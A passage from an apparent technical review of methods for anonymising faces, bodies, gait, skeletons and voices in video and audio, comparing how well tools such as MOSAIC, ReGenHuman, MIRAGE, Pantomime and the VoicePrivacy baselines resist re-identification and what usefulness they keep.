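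Few attackers can use this, because somebody who can edit a picture before FIVA processes it usually has the clear picture already. The danger is more realistic if an attacker can tamper with a camera without seeing its footage, or if real weather has a similar effect, which the tests with simulated snow and fog do not establish.

Rosberg and colleagues tested two defences. Retraining FIVA's recogniser on altered faces cut the leak at the stricter threshold from 7% to 2–3% for an attacker using the original ArcFace. They then slightly blurred the picture given to the recogniser, but not the one FIVA uses to generate the new face, which reduced the leak almost to zero for attackers using three other recognisers. They have not yet tested an attacker who knows about the defences and adapts to them.

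### Which claims survive an adapted attacker

The $1/k$ limit holds against every attacker, but only for a fixed collection with one picture of each person, so it does not apply to video or most photograph archives.

The least supported claim is that people can recognise a protected face when software cannot. A face that friends can recognise must contain identifying information, and a network can learn to use it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved such protection impossible, but no tool they tested provided it.

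Complete replacement has held up best, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because none of these studies tried FaceLinkGen's method on DeepPrivacy or CIAGAN. FIVA generates the new face from the real one, whereas DeepPrivacy deletes the real face first. Rosberg and colleagues note that in earlier work they reversed FIVA and two similar systems after collecting enough examples of their output, and suggest that such systems leave a predictable pattern in the new face. Deletion is safer for a person who needs anonymity, although the researcher loses the real expression and gaze.

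## Recognising people in video by body, clothing and walk

Street cameras rarely get a clear view of a face, so the software that follows people from one camera to the next relies on their whole appearance. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* tested six such systems on five collections of pedestrian pictures. On average, the right person was the top match in 66.7% of searches with clear faces and 65.5% with blurred ones. Training the systems on blurred pictures raised the blurred-face figure to 66.3%.

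If tracking software recognises people nearly as often with their faces blurred, the rest of the picture must be enough to identify them, and the blurred collection is not anonymous. The paper nevertheless concludes that datasets "can be safely anonymized" this way, because blurring the faces left the pictures almost as useful for developing such software.

On one collection, black patches over the faces lowered the best system's accuracy only from 95.5% to 94.6%. The faces may have mattered so little because they were tiny. In one sample picture, the whole person fits into 64 by 128 pixels. The result shows that hiding the faces more thoroughly would achieve little here, but faces may still matter in close-up footage. Anonymising the whole body is still less common than anonymising the face, according to *Privacy Beyond the Face*, a study of cameras in factories.

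### How software matches clothes, bodies and walks

Appearance matching starts by cutting out a rectangle around each person. A network trained to ignore changes in camera angle and lighting turns the rectangle into an embedding, as it would with a face. The method relies partly on the colours and patterns of clothing, so it works best over a few minutes or hours, while people are wearing the same clothes.

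Matching people is harder when they have changed clothes. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) describes three approaches: training a network to separate clothing from other features, making it rely on traits such as build, or fitting a three-dimensional model of the body and comparing its measurements. All three tend to need reasonably clear footage. *BarbieGait* (2026) reports that one recent system scored 97.1% on one set of videos with changed clothes and 74.1% on another.

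Gait recognition uses body shape and the movements of walking. Most systems work from silhouettes, in which software paints the person white and everything else black. The simplest method lines up the silhouettes from $T$ frames and averages them:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t(x,y)$$

Here $S_t(x,y)$ is 1 if pixel $(x,y)$ belongs to the person in frame $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The trunk is bright because it is in nearly the same place in every frame, while the swinging arms and legs leave grey smears that show how far they move. Newer systems, such as GaitBase, use a neural network to compute an embedding from the silhouettes.

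A silhouette shows no face, skin or clothing pattern. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *GaitProtector* that people who share data often treat silhouettes as a safe substitute for video. In the paper's tests on a standard set of walks recorded in a laboratory, a recognition system picked the right person from silhouettes alone 89.6% of the time.

### How MOSAIC replaces everyone in a video

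Since the body, clothes and walk can all identify someone, several groups have tried to replace the whole person. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) aimed to show a different person performing the same action in the same scene. Their system, MOSAIC, combines existing models without further training and works in three stages.

MOSAIC first finds the people in each frame. Segmentation software outlines everything that looks human, and a second model that interprets pictures and text sorts the outlines into real people, artworks, shadows and uncertain cases. The sorting matters because one of the two test sets was filmed with camera glasses in the Belvedere Museum in Vienna, where visitors stand among painted and sculpted figures. MOSAIC replaces the uncertain cases along with the real people, because missing a real person would expose them, while replacing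 a statue only damages the background.

In the second stage, a model describes the person's gender, age group, build, skin tone and clothing, and fixed rules pick a different value for each to define a new identity. A slim young woman in a dress might become a muscular elderly man in a leather jacket.

In the third stage, MOSAIC cuts the people out and a video generator fills the holes. If $V$ is the original video, with brightness from 0 to 1, and $M$ is 1 inside the outlines and 0 elsewhere, the generator receives

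$$V(1-M)+0.5\,M$$

so every pixel of a person becomes mid-grey and the scene stays as it was. The generator also receives the outlines and a written description of the new person. It produces up to 81 frames together, which keeps the new person's appearance steady. DeepPrivacy2, an earlier whole-body tool from the makers of DeepPrivacy, treats each frame separately, so its people flicker.

An appearance matcher found the right clip 12.2% of the time when Chen and colleagues removed the original pixels, and 23.3% of the time when they gave the generator the untouched museum footage. Even with the pixels removed, the new person often keeps the original's apparent gender, regardless of the description, because the body has to fit the same outline.

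### Why the test separates the clips in time

Chen and colleagues tested anonymised video by giving an attacker clear footage of a person and having it search for the same person's anonymised clip. If both came from the same instant, the attacker could match the pose, camera angle and background without recognising anyone. A same-instant search of museum footage that had not been anonymised succeeded every time. When the clear pictures came from the first 40% of each clip and the footage being searched came from the last 40%, success fell to 29.4%. They therefore used the separated version as their main test.

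The table gives results for 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a collection of videos of people filmed by others. The first four columns give rank-1 accuracy as a percentage, and guessing would score about 2%. For gait, the attacker compared the first half of each clip with the second. Pose agreement measures how closely the joints match their original positions, with 1 as a perfect match. The next column gives the percentage of clips that an action classifier labelled the same way before and after treatment. The scene score measures how closely everything except the people matches the original, with 1 meaning no change.

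| Treatment | Appearance | Clothes-changing | Face | Gait | Pose agreement | Same action label | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 83.0 | – | – | – |
| Whole body blurred | 78.7 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 0.628 | 14 | 0.981 |
| Whole body filled with grey | 6.1 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 21.3 | 0.286 | 12 | 0.975 |
| DeepPrivacy2, face only | 97.5 | 95.2 | 22.4 | 76.6 | 0.913 | 40 | 0.984 |
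| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 33.1 | 30.1 | 4.9 | 74.5 | 0.883 | 8 | 0.973 |
| ReGenHuman | 63.8 | 80.8 | 26.3 | 70.2 | 0.878 | 26 | 0.939 |
| MOSAIC | 24.5 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 42.6 | 0.535 | 12 | 0.951 |

Replacing only the face did nothing to stop the appearance matcher, consistent with the 2020 finding. MOSAIC protected people much better, and among the systems that generate a new person it had the lowest or joint-lowest score against all four attackers. But an attacker choosing among 50 clips could still pick the right one 24.5% of the time by appearance and more than 40% of the time by gait. These figures are rough because there were so few clips. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the appearance figure runs from 15% to 35%.

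All four attackers used ready-made recognisers. The appearance model was trained on ordinary pedestrian pictures, the clothes-changing model on people in different outfits, the face model on ordinary faces and the gait model on laboratory walks. None was trained on MOSAIC's output, so these are direct-matching attacks. Chen and colleagues leave adapted attackers for later work.

One ready-made model exceeded the headline figure. It was an appearance model trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, not to tell people apart, and it matched 34.1% of the anonymised clips and 91.6% of the originals. It probably did this well because each rectangle contains some background as well as the person, and the background is the same at both ends of a clip. Some of the matches that remain after anonymisation may therefore come from the scene, which MOSAIC deliberately preserves. An attacker whose reference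 footage comes from another place would not have that clue.

In the museum, the face matcher still found 17.0% of the clips after MOSAIC replaced the visitors, and 16.3% when the researchers filled the visitors' outlines with grey instead. It had probably matched the faces in the paintings. When the researchers used MOSAIC to replace the painted people too, the matcher found 7.8%.

### Two very different scores for ReGenHuman

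*ReGenHuman*, by Sun, Barkataki and colleagues at Stanford University (2026), extracts a stick figure of each person's pose, an outline of the body, a depth map of the scene and a written caption. A video generator then draws new people from these. One version keeps the real background and the other replaces it too. The researchers call the method "anonymous by construction" because no pixel of the original person can reach the output.

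Their own test supports the claim. A recogniser designed to identify people even when they change clothes found the right person for 1.4% of the anonymised clips, compared with 86.6% when only the faces were blurred. Chen and colleagues got 80.8% with a recogniser from the same family.

The two tests measured different things. Sun and colleagues compared anonymised clips with a gallery of separate clear recordings, in which people might be wearing other clothes. This is closer to the situation of a stranger with an old holiday video. In the other test, both pictures came from one clip, so the clothes, room and camera were the same, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who was in the room that day.

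The caption may also help identify people. When Sun and colleagues changed "a young woman" to "an elderly woman" in one caption, the generated person changed to match. An accurate caption therefore leads the generator to recreate some of the original person's traits. In Chen and colleagues' test, the apparent gender stayed the same in 96% of ReGenHuman clips and 35% of MOSAIC clips. The guarantee about pixels is true, but it does not cover the caption, the outline or the pose.

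The 1.4% figure also needs caution because the recogniser had not adapted. It scored much higher, at 17.4%, when a plain black shape covered the whole person. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic new person misleads the recogniser, which is plausible, but they did not test this with an adapted one.

### Why keeping the pose keeps the walk

Let $P_t$ be the positions of a person's joints in frame $t$. The length and rhythm of the steps and the swing of the arms all depend on how these positions change, so any such measurement can be written as $g(P_1,\dots,P_T)$. If the software draws a new person with joints in the same places, then $P'_t=P_t$ in every frame and

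$$g(P'_1,\dots,P'_T)=g(P_1,\dots,P_T)$$

whatever the new person's face or clothes look like. If the patient in the hospital film takes a shorter step with her left leg, her replacement will too. A doctor studying her recovery needs to see that, and a colleague could recognise her by it.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The treatments in the table rank in the same order for pose agreement as for gait matching. Of the person-replacing tools, MOSAIC is the hardest to match by gait and the worst at reproducing the pose. However, the clips were not selected to show walking, and one shows two women talking, so the gait matcher may partly have recognised how people stood or the shapes of their bodies.

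*StablePrivacy*, by Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Toyota (2026), also keeps the pose. It adds heavy noise to each frame and uses an image generator to turn the noisy person into a new one, guided by a stick figure of the original pose. The generator also takes some structure from a lightly noised copy, which carries over the type and colour of some clothing. The researchers acknowledge that this could expose the only person in a crowd wearing a particular colour.

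The researchers tested StablePrivacy against gait recognition on MARS, a collection of pedestrian videos, using two ready-made versions of GaitBase. One version's rank-1 accuracy fell from 24.7% on the original videos to 13.0% on the anonymised ones, and the other's fell from 22.4% to 12.8%. These attackers could search clear videos of everyone but had not adapted to StablePrivacy, and the researchers make no claim about attackers that have.

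StablePrivacy roughly halved accuracy, but that may be due more to the videos than to the tool. On the same videos, DeepPrivacy2 lowered the first version's accuracy almost as far, to 15.0%, a drop of 39%. In Chen and colleagues' test, DeepPrivacy2 lowered gait matching by only 10%. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) tested it on existing smart-glasses footage of 20 people and found almost no difference. GaitBase scored 38.2% on the original outlines and 37.1% after DeepPrivacy2, against 11.1% for chance. StablePrivacy might also hide a person's walk less well in clearer footage.

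Hiding the outline works better. Umair and colleagues built a system that first covers each person with a grey rectangle, and GaitBase then did no better than chance. A simpler matcher, based on averaged silhouettes, still scored 17.4%, probably because the rectangle's size and shape change as the person moves.

The system also sends altered joint positions to an outside computer, which uses them to draw a new person. In a separate test with 50 walkers, a simple matcher that had not been adapted to the altered positions identified 3.8% of people from them, while a network trained on them identified 26.2%. Some of that gap arises because the network is more accurate in general. On unaltered positions, it identified 90.3% of people and the simple matcher identified 37.2%.

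The alternative is to change the walk itself. Duan and colleagues' GaitProtector alters a person's silhouettes until gait recognisers identify them as a different, chosen person. This reduced accuracy to 15.0% for the recogniser that had scored 89.6%, but another still reached 31.7%. The attackers, which the researchers call adaptive, only turned grey pixels back into black or white before matching and did not retrain on protected walks.

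GaitProtector also damaged the medical information in videos made to screen people for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. It reduced a screening program's accuracy from 91.4% to 74.2%. That loss is probably too large for a clinic, but it might be acceptable for a dataset that researchers use only to count or track people.

### What the anonymised video is still good for

MOSAIC preserves the scene well, but the evidence that it preserves the action is weak. The classifier gave the same label before and after anonymisation to only 12% of the OpenHumanVid clips, no more than when a grey shape covered the person. Replacing just the face changed the label in 60% of clips, though, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean that MOSAIC changed the action. A less strict comparison, using the classifier's scores for all 400 actions, gave MOSAIC 61%, the grey shape 45% and ReGenHuman 78%.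 ReGenHuman is therefore the better choice for studying behaviour, and MOSAIC for hiding identity.

Sun and colleagues tested usefulness by giving a model eight frames from each video and asking it multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly. The ReGenHuman results are for the version that keeps the real background.

| Treatment | People handling objects | Everyday events | Medical videos |
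|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 78.3 | 90.5 |
| Black shape over the body | 73.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 73.1 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| ReGenHuman | 82.4 | 75.4 | 85.2 |

ReGenHuman lost three to five points, while the black shape lost up to sixteen. The comparison may favour ReGenHuman, because it generates people from a caption and the researchers also used video captions to write the questions for the first and third sets. In the second set, where the questions came from an existing test, ReGenHuman's lead over the black shape was only about two points.

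Bharadwaj and colleagues trained an action classifier on anonymised videos and tested it on unaltered ones, a test that suits an organisation that wants to release training data. The classifier scored 77.5% after training on StablePrivacy's output and 81.3% after training on the originals. Much of that success came from the surroundings, since a classifier can guess that someone on a green pitch is playing cricket. With the background removed, the scores fell to 58.0% and 64.1% respectively.

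Average scores can also hide errors that would matter in a hospital. In the medical videos, ReGenHuman failed to draw a stethoscope and had trouble with intravenous drips. In one clip, it showed a nurse putting on a mask while already wearing one, which would mislead someone using the clip to check hygiene on a ward.

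## Stick figures and other motion data drawn from video

A physiotherapist comparing patients' steps, or a linguist timing gestures against speech, can often work from the positions of people's joints alone. Researchers who cannot share their video can publish these positions instead, usually drawn as a stick figure. A stick figure has no face, skin or clothes, yet in the most detailed test on skeleton recordings, a recognition model picked the right person out of 40 about three times in four. This and other tests do not support the "Maximum" privacy rating that SYNAPSIS, the project website for a masking tool called MaskAnyone, gives stick figures.

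### From video to joint coordinates

Pose estimation software finds the person in each frame and estimates where the joints are. MediaPipe, a widely used program, first draws a box around the person, and a neural network then predicts the position of each joint inside it. The program then crops the hands and face and passes them to separate models, which add the finger joints and a fine mesh of points across the face. The output is a table of numbers. A skeleton with 25 joints in three dimensions takes 75 numbers per frame, so ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second become 22,500 numbers. Drawing lines between neighbouring joints turns each frame into a stick figure.

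*MaskAnyone Toolkit* (Owoyele, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this for researchers who don't write code. It follows an earlier tool, *Masked-Piper* (Owoyele, Trujillo and colleagues, 2022). Owoyele, Schilling and colleagues distinguish hiding a person, for instance by blurring, from masking, which replaces the person with a skeleton or another face. Masking is meant to keep the expressions and gestures that linguists and psychologists study, which hiding destroys. They add that their field still needs a way to judge how much masking is enough.

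Some researchers publish blurred video instead and leave others to extract the poses. *MaskBench* (Riedel, Zafari and colleagues, 2025) masked three videos in four ways and measured the share of joints that seven pose estimators still placed close to their positions in the original. The average was 86% for blurring, 44% for an outline drawing, 23% for pixelation and 11% for a solid fill. The paper concludes that blurring best balances privacy and pose quality, but these figures measure only pose quality. The 86% also indicates a privacy risk, because anyone with a pose estimator can get most of the stick figure from a blurred video, along with whatever the blur leaves of the face and clothes.

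### Body proportions and habits of movement

A skeleton can identify someone by the lengths of the bones or by how the person moves. Scaling can remove the first kind of clue. Shrinking everyone to the same height is not enough, because a person with a 45 cm thigh and a 40 cm shin keeps the same ratio between them at any size. The software has to reset each bone to a standard length. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the positions of two neighbouring joints and $\bar L_{ij}$ is the standard length of the bone between them, it works outwards from the hips and places each new joint at

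$$p'_j=p'_i+\bar L_{ij}\,\frac{p_j-p_i}{\|p_j-p_i\|}$$

The fraction is an arrow of length 1 that points along the real bone. This gives everyone the same proportions but keeps the direction of every bone, so the bend of the knees, the swing of the arms and the timing of each step are unchanged.

In *Pantomime*, Hanisch, Todt and Strufe (2026) measured separately how well body shape and movement identify people. They fitted a standard digital body to motion-capture recordings, which splits each recording into body shape, joint angles, and the position and direction of the hips. They then trained a recogniser on one part at a time. Among 57 people walking, joint angles alone identified the person in every test recording, and body shape alone did so in 46%. Among 50 people who walked in several ways and stood up from a chair, body shape identified the person in 60% of recordings and joint angles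 in 26%. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on how the software fits the body. With a second fitting method, accuracy from joint angles fell from 100% to 47% for the walkers, and accuracy from shape fell to 10% in both groups. The 100% is also higher than the 96% the recogniser reached on the complete original data, perhaps because the fitting left traces of body size in the angles. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether joint angles or body shape matter more, but it shows that people can often still be recognised after their body shape is standardised.

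### How MIRAGE alters a skeleton

A clinic might want to send patients' skeletons to an outside company for analysis while the patients are still moving. Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) designed MIRAGE for this kind of use. It is unrelated to the smart-glasses system of the same name. It doesn't need another person's body as a substitute, and it handles each frame as it arrives. If $s_t$ holds all the joint positions in frame $t$, MIRAGE releases

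$$\hat s_t=s_t+\beta\,\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=G(s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

The neural network $G$ uses the current frame and all earlier ones to calculate a shift $\delta_t$ for every joint. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much of the shift to apply, normally all of it. The earlier frames matter because a habit such as the rhythm of someone's steps shows only over time.

During training, some networks identify the person from the altered skeleton and others identify the action. $G$ is adjusted until the first group does badly and the second does well. Another network classifies skeletons as altered or real, which pushes $G$ towards realistic output. Further loss terms penalise changes to joint positions, bone lengths and speed, but the finished system still moves each joint by an average of 21 cm, and the leg joints by about 25 cm.

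### What an adapted attacker recovers

The main test used NTU RGB+D 60, a collection of skeletons recorded from 40 people by depth cameras in a laboratory. The attacker held labelled recordings of all 40 people from other camera angles. Carr and colleagues compared MIRAGE with an earlier system by Moon and colleagues, which shifts each frame independently, and with three retargeting methods, which transfer a movement to another person's skeleton. The table gives percentages for one network design, SGN. A fixed model was trained only on unaltered skeletons, and an adapted model was trained on skeletons altered by the method being tested.

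| Method | People identified, fixed | People identified, adapted | Actions recognised, fixed | Actions recognised, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| None | 75.4 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Moon and colleagues | 44.3 | 69.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| MIRAGE | 10.4 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 83.9 |
| Retargeting: DMR | 14.2 | 38.1 | 5.0 | 43.1 |
| Retargeting: PMR | 7.3 | 24.2 | 2.4 | 19.9 |
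| Retargeting: DisentangledTMR | 22.1 | 12.2 | 75.8 | 55.4 |

MIRAGE looks effective against a fixed attacker, but an adapted attacker identified four times as many people. The strongest attacker, which used a different network design and trained for longer, reached 49.3%, almost 20 times the rate for guessing and about two thirds of the 72.8% that the same design reached on unaltered skeletons. Carr and colleagues explain that MIRAGE changes skeletons in a consistent way, which an attacker can learn. They conclude that it "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize", and say that nobody should present it as anonymisation to the people in the data.

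Action recognition followed the same pattern. Existing software recognised only 37.0% of the actions, but software trained on MIRAGE's output recognised 83.9%. The output still contained most of the information about the action, but in a form unfamiliar to existing software. That unfamiliarity probably also explains much of the protection against the fixed attacker. When the researchers applied only 30% of the shift, existing software recognised 77.7% of the actions, but an adapted attacker identified 59.6% of people.

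Action recognition is also an easy test of a skeleton's usefulness. Software can tell kicking from clapping even if the legs are 25 cm out of place, but a physiotherapist could hardly measure a patient's step length from a skeleton that inaccurate. Carr and colleagues mention gait assessment as a possible use, but their evidence of usefulness comes from action recognition.

The average also hides large differences between people. The fixed attackers identified the median person in at most 2.2% of clips, but one of them identified the most exposed person in 43.9%. The same two people were the easiest to identify for seven of the 12 recognisers, so those two probably looked or moved in an unusual way.

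Carr and colleagues repeated the test on two larger groups, where guessing would be right about 1% of the time. On NTU RGB+D 120, with 106 people, an adapted attacker identified 36.5%, down from 67.6% on unaltered skeletons, and adapted software recognised 74.8% of actions, down from 88.2%. On ETRI-Activity3D, which shows 100 people doing everyday activities, identification fell from 45.6% to 17.8% and action recognition from 90.8% to 84.9%.

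The main test may overstate the risk in one respect. The NTU cameras filmed each performance simultaneously, so the attacker's reference clips could include the same movement being tested, filmed from another angle. An attacker who only had recordings from another day would probably identify people less accurately.

### Giving the movement to another body

Retargeting replaces a person's body proportions with someone else's, but the person's style of movement can remain. In *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024), the basic method, DMR, transferred a woman's movement of crossing her hands in front of her to a larger male skeleton, and the result looked like a man mimicking her style. DMR's 38.1% identification rate in the table is consistent with this, although some traces of the original proportions may also have survived.

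PMR tries to remove the personal style as well. In *Privacy-centric Deep Motion Retargeting for Anonymization of Skeleton-Based Motion Visualization*, Carr, Xu and colleagues (2025) justify this work by noting that skeleton data only appears non-identifiable. PMR reduced an adapted attacker's identification rate to 24.2%, but even adapted software then recognised only 19.9% of the actions.

DisentangledTMR had the lowest identification rate of any method against an adapted attacker, 12.2%, but that figure may be too low. Action-recognition software trained on the method's output recognised 55.4% of actions, while software not trained on it recognised 75.8%. Training on the output should not make recognition worse, so the attacker's training may also have gone badly. An attacker can always use the unadapted model instead, so its identification rate of 22.1% is the safer figure to plan around.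 The method also needs a complete recording and a substitute skeleton, so it cannot work on a live stream.

### Pantomime and the 10% figure

Pantomime standardises the body and then changes the movement. Its best version uses VPoser, a model trained on a large collection of human poses, to compress each pose into a short code $z_t$. Similar codes stand for similar, physically plausible poses. Pantomime adds random numbers $p$ to the code and turns the result back into a pose:

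$$a_t=z_t+\gamma\,p$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the noise. Pantomime uses the same $p$ for every frame of a recording, because neighbouring frames are so alike that an attacker could easily spot noise that changed between them. In tests on the original joint positions, constant noise always protected people better than changing noise of the same strength.

The developers report that Pantomime can reduce identification to 10%, from 96% for the 57 walkers and 83% for the 50 people in the more varied set. They chose this target in advance and adjusted $\gamma$ until an adapted attacker was right about 10% of the time, so the more informative result is how good the movement still looked at that setting and at a weaker one tuned to 20%. When 224 people rated moving dots that traced the joints, they scored VPoser's version of the plain walking above "natural" on average, and its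 version of the varied set in the middle of the scale.

When Hanisch and colleagues tried a different recogniser from the one used for tuning, identification for one version tuned to 20% rose above 50%. Combining all of a person's recordings and choosing the most common name raised identification further, and identified everyone for some versions. This voting works because if the right name comes up in 20% of a person's clips and the wrong answers are scattered among 49 other people, the right name will usually still be the most common. At the 10% setting, voting raised identification only slightly for the versions that add noise to the compressed code. A hospital that publishes many sessions with the same patient therefore needs stronger noise than one that publishes a single clip.

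Movement can look natural and still be inaccurate. For example, a replacement walk could look normal but no longer show a patient's limp. Pantomime is also slow. Fitting the digital body to about an hour and a half of recordings took a week and a half on one graphics card.

### Headsets, sign language, silhouettes and faces

Virtual-reality headsets usually record only the head and two hands, far less than a skeleton, but this is enough to identify people in a very large group. Carr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nair and colleagues that identified 55,541 headset users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of movement.

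*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) presents a defence for headset motion data. Its network adds random noise to the motion consistently from frame to frame and can also adjust the timing within a one-second window. One model checks during training that the action stays the same, and another compares users' identities. The second model was 94.7% accurate on test data, but this figure doesn't measure how well the system hides people. Hanisch and colleagues say the method worked against several attackers in the published tests but needs a large training set from the application it will protect.

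Sign language is harder to anonymise because the fingers and face carry the meaning. In *Diffusion-Based 3D Sign Language Motion Anonymization*, Dai and Sako (2026) altered skeletons with 65 joints, 40 of them in the hands, and reduced identification from 81.7% to 38.0%. The study had only 22 signers, and the classifier used to measure the result had also helped to train the anonymiser. They did not retrain an attack model on the altered signing, so 38.0% probably understates the risk. In automated tests the meaning was almost unchanged, but no sign-language expert has checked it.

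SYNAPSIS also rates silhouettes as "Strong" protection, with "almost no identifying surface left", but gait recognition can identify most walkers in laboratory recordings from silhouettes alone. The rating may be fairer for someone who sits still throughout, although the outline also shows the person's build.

The skeleton tests by Carr and colleagues used 25 body joints, so they do not cover the face mesh that MediaPipe can add. A face mesh records the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth in detail. Seven facial landmarks probably kept UP-GAN's generated faces partly recognisable, and a full mesh contains many more. Researchers who study only gestures or walking can avoid that risk by leaving the face points out of the files they publish.

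## The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge: how voices are masked and scored

A hospital that has replaced a patient's face, body and walk in an interview still has to disguise her voice before sharing the recording. Speech researchers have compared ways of disguising voices in the VoicePrivacy Challenge since 2020. Teams run the same recordings through their own voice maskers, and the organisers measure how well an attacker can still match the speakers and how much of the speech is preserved. In the third edition, in 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. One system left the attacker doing little better than chance, but its output conveyed hardly any emotion.

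### One sentence through a voice masker

The organisers supplied six maskers, B1 to B6, as baselines for teams to improve on. B1 follows the usual method, and *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. Suppose the patient says, "My knee hurts when I climb the stairs."

B1 first extracts three things from the recording. One is the pitch curve, which shows how fast her vocal folds vibrate from moment to moment. A speech-recognition network converts each short slice of sound into 256 numbers meant to capture what she is saying. Another network computes a speaker embedding, a set of 512 numbers meant to capture her identity.

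The second step replaces the embedding. B1 looks through the embeddings of 1,160 other people, finds the 200 least like hers, picks 100 of those at random and averages them:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}v_j$$

This average is the pseudo-speaker's embedding. Finally, a third network generates new speech from that embedding, the patient's pitch curve, and the numbers describing her speech sounds. The result sounds like somebody else saying the same sentence with her intonation and timing.

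B1 is weak because it changes only one of the three ingredients. The numbers for the speech sounds also reflect how this patient pronounces them, and the pitch curve is entirely hers. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports that an early version had an EER of 47–58% when the attacker's enrolment recordings were unmasked, which looked like complete protection. When the attacker masked those recordings too, the EER fell to 26–37%. In the 2024 test, against a fully adapted attacker, B1 had an EER of 6.1%, barely above the 4.6% for untreated speech.

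In the doctoral thesis *Voice Anonymization*, Panariello (2025) examined maskers of this type and found that the components left unmasked carry traces of the speaker into the new voice. Panariello concludes that altering the embedding is the wrong way to protect speakers.

### Shifting resonances without a trained model

B2 uses the McAdams method, which needs no training data. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies more than others, and these resonances help to give each voice its character. To find them, the software predicts each point of the sound wave from the $p$ points before it:

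$$s_n=\sum_{k=1}^{p}a_k\,s_{n-k}+e_n$$

The weights $a_k$ describe the resonances. The remainder $e_n$ is whatever the prediction misses, including the buzz of the vocal folds. The software converts the weights into a set of angles, one for each resonance, with larger angles for higher frequencies. It then changes each angle $\phi$ to

$$\phi'=\phi^{\alpha}$$

and rebuilds the speech with the original remainder. B2 draws a new $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9 for every recording.

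At 16,000 points per second, an angle of 1 radian corresponds to about 2,500 Hz. A resonance there does not move, because 1 to any power is 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, other resonances move towards 2,500 Hz, so one at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz and one at 4,000 Hz moves to about 3,650 Hz.

The masked voice keeps the patient's pitch, rhythm and accent. B2's equal error rate in 2024 was 4.5%, so it gave no measurable protection against the adapted attacker. It also made the speech much harder for software to transcribe.

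Simply raising or lowering the pitch is not much better. One team in the 2022 challenge relied on pitch shifting, and Panariello reports that this team's system and B2 were the weakest that year, with EERs of about 8%. Pitch shifting leaves the shape and timing of the pitch curve largely intact, and an attacker who trains on shifted speech can probably learn to ignore the shift.

People found the same voices far harder to match than software did. When listeners compared pitch-shifted recordings with clear ones, their ratings gave an EER of 42%, against 22% for unaltered speech. The figure is rough because they made only 104 comparisons for each masker, and unlike the software, they had not been trained on altered voices. As with blurred faces, software may still recognise a masked voice that people cannot.

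### What the newer baselines let through

The other four baselines pass on less of the original speech. B3 converts the sentence to a series of speech sounds and synthesises new speech from them. A GAN generates the pseudo-speaker's embedding, and B3 rejects it if its cosine similarity to the original speaker's is 0.7 or more. B3 also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, so a sound at 200 Hz can move to anywhere from 120 to 280 Hz. But it keeps the original length of every sound, which preserves the patient's rhythm.

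B5 and B6 keep the exact pitch curve, as B1 does, but round off the numbers that describe the speech sounds. They replace each set of numbers $x$ with the nearest entry in a fixed list $C$:

$$q(x)=\arg\min_{c\in C}\|x-c\|$$

If the patient's "ee" is (0.9, 1.2), a colleague's is (1.1, 0.8) and the nearest entry for both is (1, 1), both are replaced by (1, 1) and the difference between their pronunciations disappears. The baselines B5 and B6 use different networks to produce the numbers. B5's was pretrained on 24,100 hours of speech, while B6's is smaller and was not pretrained.

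B4, which Panariello helped to design, uses a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of whole-number codes and can turn them back into sound. B4 converts the patient's sentence into codes for what she says, then adds sound codes from a recording of the pseudo-speaker. A language model continues the sequence with new sound codes that fit both. B4 receives no pitch curve, yet Panariello found that its output followed the original pitch well. Either the codes for her words contain some information about pitch, or the model can predict it from the sentence.

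### How the attacker worked in 2024

The first challenge, in 2020, officially tested only attackers whose recogniser had not trained on masked speech. After the competition, the organisers added an attacker whose recogniser had trained on it, as Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues explain in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021). This stronger attacker became the standard in 2022, and the 2024 edition gave it a newer recogniser, a neural network called ECAPA-TDNN.

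To adapt the recogniser, each team ran 104,014 recordings of 921 people through its own masker, and the organisers trained a fresh copy of ECAPA-TDNN on the output. None of those people appeared in the test.

The test recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. Teams masked 1,496 recordings of 40 people. The attacker had 438 enrolment recordings of 29 of these people, about 15 each, and ran them through the same masker. The recogniser compared each test recording with every enrolled person of the same sex, which produced 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs.

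The published EER averages one figure for women and one for men, which can differ widely. For untreated speech, they were 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. Each comparison used a single masked recording, so the EER probably understates the risk to someone whose whole interview is shared.

The earlier challenges required one pseudo-speaker per person, so that people in a conversation would still sound different. In 2024 the maskers had to treat each recording separately, and most chose a new pseudo-speaker for each one. That suits a call centre that sends single recordings to an outside company for analysis, but in the hospital film, the patient's voice might change from one sentence to the next.

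### Measuring words and emotion

Word error rate measures how accurately software transcribes the masked speech. If the correct text has $N$ words, and the transcript has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra ones, then

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

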